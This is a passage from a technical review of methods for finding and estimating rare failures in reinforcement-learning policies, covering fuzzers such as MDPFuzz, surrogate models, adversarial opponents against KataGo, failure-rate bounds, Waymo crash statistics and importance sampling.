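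Finding the furthest point becomes impractical with many settings, so Prior Random Testing handles them one at a time. It starts with the setting that has the widest gap between earlier values, measured as a fraction of that setting's range. After choosing a value in that gap, it keeps only the earlier tests with the closest values for that setting, and looks for the widest gap among them in the remaining settings. With 100 earlier tests and two settings, it keeps about ten after the first choice. Narrowing the tests this way lets it avoid repeating combinations as well as single values. It also adds randomness, which the tester controls with a number called the confidence. At a confidence of 1, the new value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. At 20, the confidence used in the experiments, it usually falls very close to the chosen spot.

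The last step moves the priority to where the task is hardest. Cart-pole is harder when the cart and pole start far from balance, so the ends of the ranges are already the right place to begin. In mountain car, the hardest start should be near the middle, at the bottom of the valley with no speed. For such tasks, Lin and colleagues swap the ends and the middle. On a range from 0 to 1, a value t becomes 0.5 − t if it is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − t otherwise. In the example above, the method would still choose 1 and then 0.5, but the tester would use 0.5 and then 0 instead. This changes only which parts of the range are tested first, and the tests stay evenly spread.

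### How much it saved

The researchers tried the method on four policies that rarely fail, repeating each experiment 20 times and counting the tests needed to find the first failure.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | Prior Random Testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 87% |
| Lunar lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 87% |
| Mountain car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 80% |
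| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 58% |

The method cuts the number of tests needed to find a failure by more than half on every task, although the humanoid figure may overstate the reduction. With 112 failures in 100,000 tests, random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find one, so its 20 runs seem to have been unlucky. Compared with that average, the reduction is about 41%.

The other baselines were MDPFuzz, another fuzzer called CureFuzz, a search for varied behaviour, and a generative model that proposes tests. Prior Random Testing needed the fewest tests on three of the four tasks, but on the humanoid its advantage over CureFuzz and the behaviour search could be due to chance. On mountain car, MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. The failures there lay to one side of the predicted middle, and the rewards fell steadily towards them, so MDPFuzz could use the rewards to guide its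 search. In cart-pole, every passed test earned the same reward, so the rewards gave no such guidance, and MDPFuzz needed 2,341 tests.

These results cover only how quickly a method finds its first failure, and a method that finds one quickly may not find the most failures overall. The experiments also did not separate the benefit of even spacing from the benefit of starting with hard tasks.

### The shapes of failures

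Even spacing helps only if failures occupy regions large enough to hit. Chen and colleagues had sorted software failures into blocks, strips and isolated points. Lin and colleagues tested which of these shapes occur in learned policies. They trained three policies for each of the three smaller tasks, with eight algorithms in all, and ran up to 100,000 tests per task. They found blocks of failures in the regions they had expected to be hard, whichever algorithm had trained the policy. They also found isolated failures elsewhere. Prioritized tests find the blocks quickly, but isolated failures turn up only slowly, as the tests fill in the rest of the space.

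They left out the humanoid, whose starting pose has 47 settings, because even two values per setting would give about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ combinations. The number of settings also limits the method itself. It treats a failure region as a block that spans a fraction N^(−1/M) of each setting's range, where N is the number of tests and M the number of settings. With 2,000 tests and two settings, the fraction is about 2%. With CARLA's 66 settings, it is about 89%, so 2,000 evenly spread tests would reliably find only a block that spans most of every setting's range. For a large policy, evenly spread tests are therefore useful mainly when they vary only a handful of settings that someone has picked out as important.

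A domain expert can pick the settings and their hard values. Lin and colleagues based their difficulty estimates on the task description, and they list similar estimates for other benchmarks, such as that more vehicles on the road make driving harder in CARLA. A driving instructor could also say which few settings matter most, which value of each is hardest, and how sure they are, which the tester can translate into the confidence the method uses. However, the method takes only one hard value per setting, so it can't directly use advice such as "rain is only a problem at night". The tester would have to add those combinations by hand.

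### Do policies fail where the task is hard?

Eniser and colleagues used metamorphic tests to show that a policy can pass a hard task and fail an easier one. If that happened often, an expert's sense of difficulty would be a poor guide to where to test. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they spread tests over the whole space rather than running only the hardest ones. The blocks they found suggest that difficulty is still a useful guide on small control tasks, where harder mostly means starting further from balance.

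Evidence from video games is more mixed. A fuzzer found tests that one policy failed, and Betten and colleagues ran them on 20 other strong policies for the same game. On average, a test caused 88% of the other policies to fail in Space Invaders, 50% in Seaquest, 42% in Asterix and 24% in Breakout. Most of the difficulty in Breakout was therefore specific to the original policy, and no expert could have predicted it from the task alone. The Space Invaders figure probably overstates how much difficulty the policies share, because a separate set of 15 policies could pass only 38% of those tests between them, and some of the rest may be impossible to pass.

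Testing only the hardest cases also narrows the range of situations the tests cover. When Betten and colleagues selected the 2,500 Space Invaders tests that defeated the most policies, the runs produced only about 2.3 distinct observations per test. A selection that also required variety produced about 31. The hardest tests were mostly near-copies of one another, and a failure in that game meant losing within ten steps, so the policies had little time to encounter anything else.

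An evaluator can guard against a wrong estimate of difficulty by reserving part of the budget, perhaps a third, for tests spread evenly regardless of difficulty. If other policies for the same task are available, the evaluator can check the expert's ranking by running them on a few configurations ranked as easy and hard. If those policies fail no more often on the hard configurations, the evaluator should lower the confidence in the ranking and spread the tests more evenly.

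## Searching a simulator for failures

An evenly spread plan takes into account which configurations have already been tested, but not the results. If a car narrowly misses a cyclist in one test, an obvious next step is to run a similar test, perhaps with the cyclist half a metre closer. Search methods automate this by using earlier results to choose the next configuration. They differ mainly in which results they treat as promising and how much computation they use for each choice.

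### The MDPFuzz loop

In 2022, Pang and colleagues published MDPFuzz, the fuzzer that later studies most often use for comparison. It needs only black-box access. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, by Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, describes its steps and checks the original results.

1. Draw a number of configurations at random and run the policy from each.
2. Change each configuration very slightly and run it again. The absolute difference between the two returns is the configuration's sensitivity. If a car earns 90 from one starting point and 40 from another a few centimetres away, the sensitivity is 50. All these configurations go into a pool.
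3. Pick a configuration from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. Alter it at random and run the result.
4. If the run fails, record the new configuration as a failure.
5. If the run passes, add the new configuration to the pool only if it earned a lower return than the one it came from, or if the policy passed through an unusual sequence of states. Measure its sensitivity, then go back to step 3 until the time runs out.

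MDPFuzz judges how unusual a sequence is by its density,

D = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ),

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states of the run, and the product covers every step from one state to the next. Two statistical models supply the values of p. One describes single states and the other describes pairs of consecutive states, each as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Dividing the density of a pair by the density of its first state gives the density of the next state given the current one, so the whole product is the density of the path. If D is below a threshold (0.01 in the original experiments), the path counts as new, and MDPFuzz updates both models with it.

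Preferring lower returns steers the search towards failure, and the density check is meant to stop it repeating the same kind of run. Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with the density check than without it.

### The replication

Mazouni and colleagues found serious bugs in the original program. In a task where several agents cooperate to cover a set of landmarks, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the stored state changed during the run and ended up as the run's final state. Tests from these states were very short, and fixing the code cut the number of tests run in the same time by more than half. The original result for this task could be reproduced only with the bug in place, so the bug was probably present in the original experiments. On the two-legged walker, about 20% of the random alterations changed nothing.

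The comparison was also doubtful. The published code included a version without the density check for only one of the four tasks, and that version was slowed by calculating densities it then ignored. With the bugs fixed and the wasted calculation removed, the version without the check found more failures on every task except CARLA.

The researchers then rewrote both versions from the published description and added three tasks, for a total of seven: aircraft collision avoidance, the walker, CARLA, cooperative navigation, cart-pole, a lunar lander and a taxi on a grid. The version without the density check found at least as many failures on every task, and found 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in collision avoidance. Both versions ran 5,000 tests per task, so speed cannot explain the difference. The density check also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where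 the simulator is slow.

The researchers tried other settings for the density models, but none justified the extra work. One likely reason is that the formula multiplies hundreds of densities together, so the result was usually close to zero or enormous. This made it little use for telling a slightly unusual run from a very unusual one.

Both versions beat random testing on six tasks but only matched it on the lunar lander. The lander policy was also the hardest to make fail, with a failure rate of about 0.5%. Lin and colleagues later had a similar result with a lunar lander that failed in 0.16% of random tests. MDPFuzz needed an average of 616 tests to find a failure, while random testing needed 533. Some of that lander's safe landings earned low rewards, which drew the search away from the failures. Two landers are limited evidence, but the result matters because evaluators will mostly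 be asked to judge policies that rarely fail.

### Five fuzzers against random testing

The broadest comparison so far is the July 2026 study by Kang and colleagues. They gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on the mountain car, the walker and CARLA, and repeated everything five times. They ran the updated MDPFuzz from the replication rather than the original because of the finding that simpler guidance worked better. Their version therefore probably ran without the density check.

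Three of the other fuzzers look for novelty in different ways. CureFuzz trains one network to predict the output of another and treats a large prediction error as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. G-Model uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to learn what normal tests look like and produce unusual ones. SeqDivFuzz ends repetitive runs early.

QDFuzz uses quality-diversity search, which looks for a varied collection of good solutions rather than a single best one. Usually, the tester chooses a few numbers that describe behaviour, such as how far the walker gets and how much it leans, and divides their ranges into cells. Each cell stores the test that came closest to failure with that kind of behaviour. The program alters a stored test, runs it, and keeps the new one if its cell is empty or if it came closer to failure than the test already there. The program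 therefore never compares a test in which the walker leans forwards with one in which it leans backwards. The tester has to choose the numbers by hand, which makes the method harder to apply to a new task.

The table gives averages over the five repeats and includes only failures that passed the reference-policy check.

| Method | Mountain car: failures | Walker: failures | Walker: tests run | Walker: share of tests that failed | CARLA: failures |
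|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 359,301 | 3.3% | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 444,764 | 1.8% | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 131,919 | 5.6% | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 100,906 | 1.0% | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 87,379 | 1.1% | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 7,413 | 1.3% | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task, but its lead on the mountain car task was only about 2%. In CARLA, its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, far ahead of three fuzzers designed to improve on it.

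Much of this is due to speed. SeqDivFuzz completed about one sixtieth as many walker tests as random testing, and a smaller share of them failed. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped early on the two simpler tasks because they discard starting configurations as they go. CureFuzz found 1,000 failures in every walker run, the same as the number of starting configurations, so it apparently discarded each configuration after a single failure.

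In CARLA, MDPFuzz's failures formed 2.0 behaviour clusters, the fewest of the six methods, while G-Model's 188 failures formed 10.4. The methods' results also overlapped so little that Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast fuzzer, such as MDPFuzz, with one that searches for variety, such as QDFuzz.

### Retraining and monitoring with the failures

A developer given a list of failures will probably retrain the policy on them and return a version that passes. Kang and colleagues tried this on the walker. They retrained the policy on a mix of 10,000 steps from failed runs and 90,000 ordinary training steps, gave the steps from failed runs ten times the weight, and repeated the 12-hour search.

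Retraining the policy on the failures that QDFuzz found gave the largest improvement when the same fuzzer tested it again. QDFuzz then found 1,414 failures, down 41.5% from 2,418. But MDPFuzz found 30.7% more failures in the retrained policy than in the original. On 1,000 random configurations, the retrained policy failed 19 times and the original 16, a difference small enough to be chance. More worryingly, retraining caused about 15 new failures on configurations that the original policy had passed, while fixing about 12 of the original 16.

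Retraining on other sets of failures gave different results. After retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures, the smallest set, every fuzzer found between 2.0% and 79.5% fewer failures, but the failure rate on random configurations stayed at 1.6%. After retraining on CureFuzz's failures, random testing found 47.8% more failures. An evaluator who receives a repaired policy should therefore test it with a fuzzer that the developer did not use for the repair, and with new random configurations.

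Testers can also use failures to train a monitor that warns of trouble during a run. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers that use 25 steps of observations and actions to predict a fall. The classifiers were 93% to 100% accurate, even on failures from a different fuzzer, and raised false alarms on at most 5.2% of safe samples.

Real monitoring would be harder. Each failure sample covered the last 25 steps before the fall, when the walker may already have been toppling, and 30% of all samples came from failures. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe 25-step stretches, and its errors were independent, it would raise an alarm in about 6% of safe 300-step runs, since each contains 12 such stretches. Only 1.6% of runs end in a fall.

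### Predicting failures before running them

The fuzzers above run most of the tests they generate. That is reasonable when a run takes a tenth of a second, but not when it takes half a minute or needs a real robot. A surrogate is a fast model that predicts whether a test would fail, so a tester can consider thousands of configurations and run only the ones it rates most likely to fail.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, built Indago, which searches for failures using a surrogate trained on the policy's training log. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the policy failed almost everywhere, and trained a small neural network on the rest to predict from a configuration whether the episode would fail. Indago starts from a configuration that failed in training, finds the setting that most affects the predicted chance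 of failure, and changes that setting to raise it. For example, if the direction a parked car faces has the largest effect, Indago turns the car further. It repeats this until the search time runs out, then runs the configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure in the simulator.

On a parking task and a driving task, only about a quarter of the configurations that the network labelled as failures had failed, and it missed more than 80% of the real failures. Its predictions were still useful because random tests rarely fail. Out of 100 driving tests, random testing found 1 failure on average. Choosing the highest-scoring configurations from large random batches found 5, and the step-by-step search found 11. A genetic algorithm, which combines and alters a population of configurations, found 42, but the policy's behaviour in those failures was less varied. On the humanoid, the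 same four methods found 1, 1, 3 and 4.

Indago uses only the start and outcome of each logged episode. DreamTest, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses everything in between. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what the policy will do next and how the environment will respond. Given a new configuration, the world model generates several imagined episodes without running the simulator or the policy.

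At each step t of an imagined episode, the model gives a probability dₜ that the episode ends there, assuming it has lasted that long, and a score yₜ for how likely the ending is to be a failure. The weight of step t is the probability that the episode lasts until then and ends at that point,

wₜ = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁) × dₜ.

The episode's score is the sum of wₜyₜ over all steps, and the configuration's score is the average over the imagined episodes. Suppose an episode has a 10% chance of ending at the first step, a 50% chance of ending at the second if it gets there, and otherwise ends at the third. The weights wₜ are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the failure scores yₜ are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the episode scores 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.425. Because the researchers trained the model on extra failures, the score is used only to rank configurations and isn't a probability of failure.

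In the main comparison, each method proposed 50 tests, and the researchers counted the failures not already in the training log. The table shows the best combination of surrogate and search method for each task, with scores averaged over ten separately trained models.

| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% |
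| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

The humanoid gain could be due to chance. The best search method also differed between tasks, and an evaluator would not know in advance which to use. Imagining the episode helped most where the outcome depends on a long series of decisions. Scoring configurations with the same trained model but without imagining the episodes made predictions much worse for driving but hardly changed them for the humanoid, whose starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

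Xu and colleagues also identified two problems with earlier work on surrogates. The first is stale labels. Earlier studies treated the logged outcomes as correct, but some no longer hold for the final policy. When the researchers re-ran the logged parking configurations with the final policy, the recorded failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. DreamTest still made the best predictions on average with the new outcomes.

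Searches that start from logged failures can also find the same failures again. On the driving task, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced 50 tests, of which 36.8 failed on average, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures in the log. Some of Indago's 42 driving failures may also be copies, since that search started from logged failures too and the count included every failure. Even the failures that Xu and colleagues count as new may be close to old ones, because a failure counts as new if one setting differs in the fourth decimal place.

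An outside evaluator can use these methods only if the developer shares the training log, and DreamTest needs the record of every step.

### Opponents trained to win

In a game, much of what a policy faces comes from the other player, so a tester can train an opponent to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent started untrained and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weaker versions of KataGo, then stronger ones that searched further ahead. The researchers needed to run KataGo's network on any position, but did not need to see its weights.

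The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new opponent, which builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about this research, KataGo has many chances to save its stones but still rates its chance of winning as high even after its position is lost.

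This second opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, yet it loses to amateurs. *ResTNet* (2024), which proposes a new network design as a defence, notes that human players easily recognise the circular pattern, and that amateurs can copy the strategy and beat KataGo themselves. KataGo beats professionals, and tests against strong players had not revealed this weakness.

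Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each one.

The developer of KataGo had already added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, and the defended versions performed well against the original opponent. But one new opponent won 91% of games against a defended version by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. Another used a larger circular pattern to win 56% of games against a later version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

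For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. The final version beat the opponents from all the earlier rounds, but a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defence, won 81% of games against it when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The defence did give some protection, since the same opponent won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

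The third defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. An opponent adapted to the new network won 78% of games against it. The three defences made attacks harder but did not prevent them, so an evaluator cannot accept a repair just because the original attack no longer works.

In Go, it is unusually easy to tell whether a policy could have avoided a loss. The rules limit what the opponent can do, and an amateur can beat the opponent that beat KataGo, so KataGo's losses were clearly avoidable. In a driving simulator, a car trained to cause collisions could ram the tested car, and that collision would not show whether the tested policy drives well. The evaluator would have to limit how the other car may drive and check that a competent driver could have avoided the collision.

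### Choosing a method

The choice of search method depends first on how long one run takes. A random test on the walker took about a tenth of a second, so methods that spent longer choosing each test fell behind. In an extreme example from Lin and colleagues, MDPFuzz needed far fewer tests than Prior Random Testing to find a failure on the mountain car, but took more than twice as long (4.7 seconds against 2.2).

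In a slow simulator, the number of failures a method finds depends mainly on the share of its tests that fail. QDFuzz had the highest share on the walker. If every run had taken a fifth of a second longer and the shares had stayed the same, QDFuzz would have found as many failures as MDPFuzz. With 30-second runs, each method could run 1,440 tests in 12 hours, and QDFuzz would find about 80 failures, MDPFuzz 48 and random testing 26. These figures are rough because the shares come from much longer searches.

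Surrogates are worth training when simulator runs are even slower. DreamTest's ten models take about three to ten hours to train one after another, but can then rank 3,000 configurations in about 30 seconds. Xu and colleagues report that MDPFuzz and random testing each found, on average, fewer than one new failure in 50 tests on the parking and driving tasks. MDPFuzz had little chance to learn from so few tests, but an evaluator with a real robot may not be able to run many more.

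The best way to search also depends on the number of settings. With two to four, random or evenly spread tests are hard to beat, unless the rewards happen to guide the search towards failures. The search needs guidance when there are dozens of settings, but some kinds of guidance become too slow. MDPFuzz's density check took about 553 seconds per test on the humanoid's 47 settings. Preparing 2,000 starting configurations would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues switched the check off.

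Whatever search method the evaluator uses, they should spend part of the time on random testing. It takes little effort and shows whether the search is helping. Kang and colleagues recommend G-Model for finding rare and unusual failures, but when Lin and colleagues ran it 20 times on a mountain car policy, 19 of the runs found no failure in 100,000 tests. Random testing needed about 2,200 tests to find one. An evaluator who had used only G-Model would probably have concluded that the policy was safe.

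### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The six methods in the comparison of fuzzers tested the same walker, but the share of tests that failed ranged from 1.0% to 5.6%. In CARLA, it ranged from 3.8% to 15.2%. The results differed because each method chose different tests. A search's failure rate is far higher than the rate in ordinary use when the search works well, and can be lower when it works badly.

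The total number of failures is even harder to interpret, because it grows with the length of the search and the speed of the computer, and depends on what counts as a separate failure. Kang and colleagues count two failures as different if either the starting configuration or the path differs, so a car that hits the same wall from two slightly different starting positions adds two to the total.

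Finding fewer failures also doesn't show that a policy has become safer, as the walker retrained on QDFuzz's failures illustrates. To estimate how often a policy fails in use, the evaluator has to state how often each kind of configuration occurs there, then either draw tests at those frequencies or correct the results for the difference.

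## Estimating how often a policy fails

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw starting configurations at the frequencies expected in use, run the policy from each, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. But a policy good enough to deploy may pass every test the evaluator has time to run, which gives an unbelievable estimate of zero. The evaluator can still calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

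### Runs without a failure

Let p be the true failure rate. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. A policy with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure.

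*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives exact upper bounds on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. A robot that succeeds 20 times in a row might still fail about one time in seven. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 runs without a failure, which would take about 35 days on one machine at ten seconds each.

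Any failure during the test raises the number of runs needed.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after n runs | Runs needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 | 35 days |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 | 55 days |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 | 73 days |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051,000 | 122 days |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1,696,000 | 196 days |

The Clopper-Pearson method computes these bounds from the exact probability of each number of failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying black-box policies, uses it because the usual bell-curve approximation is unsafe for rates near zero. After a test with no failures, that approximation gives a margin of error of zero, as if the policy were perfect.

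The evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose they plan to stop at 300,000 runs and pass the policy if there are no failures, but continue to 474,000 after a single failure and pass it if there are no more. A policy that fails exactly 1 time in 100,000 would then have two chances to pass, and would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The runs also have to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, and simulated runs can have the same problem. If 300,000 runs use only 1,000 street layouts, and the layout alone decides whether the car crashes, the evaluator has done only 1,000 independent tests. The bound is then 0.3%, which is 300 times higher than it would be for 300,000 independent runs.

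### How many miles a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

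Measuring the death rate would take much longer than bounding it. The random variation in a count of x rare events is about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. For a margin of 20%, x must be about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe from fatal crashes.

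A decade later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost reached the calculated distance of 275 million miles. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. But the calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would put the upper bound on the fatality rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate in 2013. With one death, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to reach the same bound.

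The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes. They had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries where human drivers would have had 58, which is 95% lower. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports, and other researchers can reproduce it.

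The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as common practice in vehicle safety research, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole, but an evaluator judging the latest version cannot assume it fails at the average rate of its predecessors.

### What a good average can hide

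In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Another seemed to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The company had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted it starting November 11. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

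The restriction is consistent with the crash figures because the two concern different driving. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, since the company has few freeway miles. It also counts injuries and airbag deployments, so a car that enters a closure and hits nobody would not affect it.

Even an average that included freeways could hide the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a construction closure once in a million miles and has an injury crash in half of those closures. This would add 0.5 crashes per million miles to Waymo's 0.67. The car would be dangerous to people working in the closures, but its total of 1.17 would still be 69% below the human rate.

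An average can hide large differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. These front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still have. The figures don't account for fault, so they don't show how many of these crashes the cars could have avoided.

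Results can also differ between cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles. Overall, the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but they had more in Austin. Waymo's newer data shows 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so both could be right.

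To learn about a rare situation, an evaluator has to test it separately. Showing that a car fails in fewer than 1% of construction closures takes about 300 runs without a failure. If closures came up once in a million miles, a car would have to drive about 300 million miles in ordinary traffic to encounter that many. A simulator can produce 300 closures in an afternoon, if someone thought to include them and they look enough like real ones.

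### Drawing failures more often and correcting for it

Importance sampling lets an evaluator concentrate on dangerous configurations and still estimate the ordinary failure rate. Write p(x) for the probability of configuration x in ordinary use, and q(x) for the probability that the tester draws it. F(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. After N runs, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ)F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

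The weight w corrects for the tester sampling dangerous configurations more often than they ordinarily occur. On average, each run contributes Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x), which equals Σ p(x)F(x), the ordinary failure rate.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the tester draws failing configurations 1,000 times more often than they occur in use. One run in 100 then fails, so 10,000 runs give about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 1/1,000, so the weights add up to 0.1. Dividing that total by the 10,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a margin of error of about 20%. At ten seconds a run, the test takes 28 hours. Ordinary sampling would need ten million runs, or more than three years, to produce as many failures.

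*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy that controls the Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, ordinary sampling would take about 2,800 episodes to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100. Fifty episodes would have only about a 2% chance of showing any failure.

The same work describes weighting every step of an episode, for tests that influence events during the run as well as at the start. An episode's weight is then the product of its steps' weights, which can be very large or very small. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the product is about 13,800, while with 0.9 it is about 0.00003. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate. An evaluator who runs new tests can avoid this by changing only the starting configuration. An evaluator who has only past records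 cannot, because another decision-maker made the choices at every step.

### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

The arithmetic above assumes that the sampler draws all failures more often. Suppose half of them happen on wet bends and half when a cyclist comes out from behind a van, and the sampler draws only the wet-bend failures more often. 10,000 runs then produce about 50 failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimate is 1 in 200,000, half the true rate. The margin of error, calculated from the 50 failures, is about 28%, so the true rate lies well outside it. More runs would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate.

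If the sampler can never draw the cyclist, weighting the runs cannot correct the estimate. The standard precaution is to draw some runs from the ordinary distribution, as the researchers who tested the Go2 policy did. Suppose a tenth of the runs come from that distribution, and failures on bends are still 1,000 times more common than in use. The sampler can then draw every configuration that could occur in use, and no run's weight can exceed 10.

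But this makes little difference to the example. Only 1,000 of the runs could include the cyclist, and there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of them fails that way. The other 99.5% of the time, the estimate is still half the true rate. If a cyclist failure occurs, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. The estimates are right on average only because rare, large overestimates balance many underestimates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls this problem "under-coverage".

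The ordinary runs give a bound that does not depend on the sampler. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the 3/n rule puts this bound at 0.3%, 300 times the true rate in the example. Importance sampling therefore saves time on the kinds of failure the sampler can reach, but ruling out other kinds takes as many ordinary runs as before.

### Learning where a policy fails

A tester needs to find out which configurations to draw more often, but when failures are rare there are few examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues (2018) therefore used weaker versions of the same policy, saved during training, which fail much more often. The researchers assumed that these versions fail on similar configurations to the final policy. The surrogates that later search methods such as Indago use to choose tests come from this method.

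1. Collect configurations and outcomes from the weaker versions. The developer may already have them from training.
2. Train a network to predict the probability f(x) that a configuration x leads to failure.
3. To find a failure, generate many ordinary configurations and run those with the highest predictions.
4. To estimate the failure rate, draw configurations at random but favour those with high predictions, then weight each result by p(x)/q(x).

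If f(x) were exactly right, making q(x) proportional to p(x)√f(x) would give the most precise estimate. A configuration that fails 1% of the time would then be drawn ten times as often, relative to its ordinary frequency, as one that fails 0.01% of the time. The square root keeps the sampler from drawing the most dangerous configurations so often that too few runs are left for the others.

In tests on simulated driving and on the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes, the method reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 in one task and 3,100 in the other. The savings were smaller for estimating the failure rate, with factors of 14 and 34, because a sound estimate requires the sampler to reach every common kind of failure, while finding a failure takes only one good prediction. Even a 34-fold saving matters, since measuring the humanoid's failure rate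 to within 20% by ordinary sampling would take about 10.6 million episodes.

The main danger is that the predictor can miss failures that appear only in the final policy, and so predict a low chance of failure for a configuration that the final policy fails. For example, a weak driving policy that crashes at the first sharp bend never reaches the motorway, so its record has no motorway failures. Outdated failures in the log, like those that Xu and colleagues found, do not by themselves bias the estimate, because the weights correct for drawing those configurations too often.

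### Building a sampler without a training log

An evaluator without the training log can build a sampler from test runs. The cross-entropy method first runs the policy on ordinary configurations and keeps the ones that came closest to failure, such as those where the car passed nearest to a pedestrian. It fits a new sampling distribution to them, draws again, and repeats until enough runs fail. The method requires a measure of how close each run came to failing.

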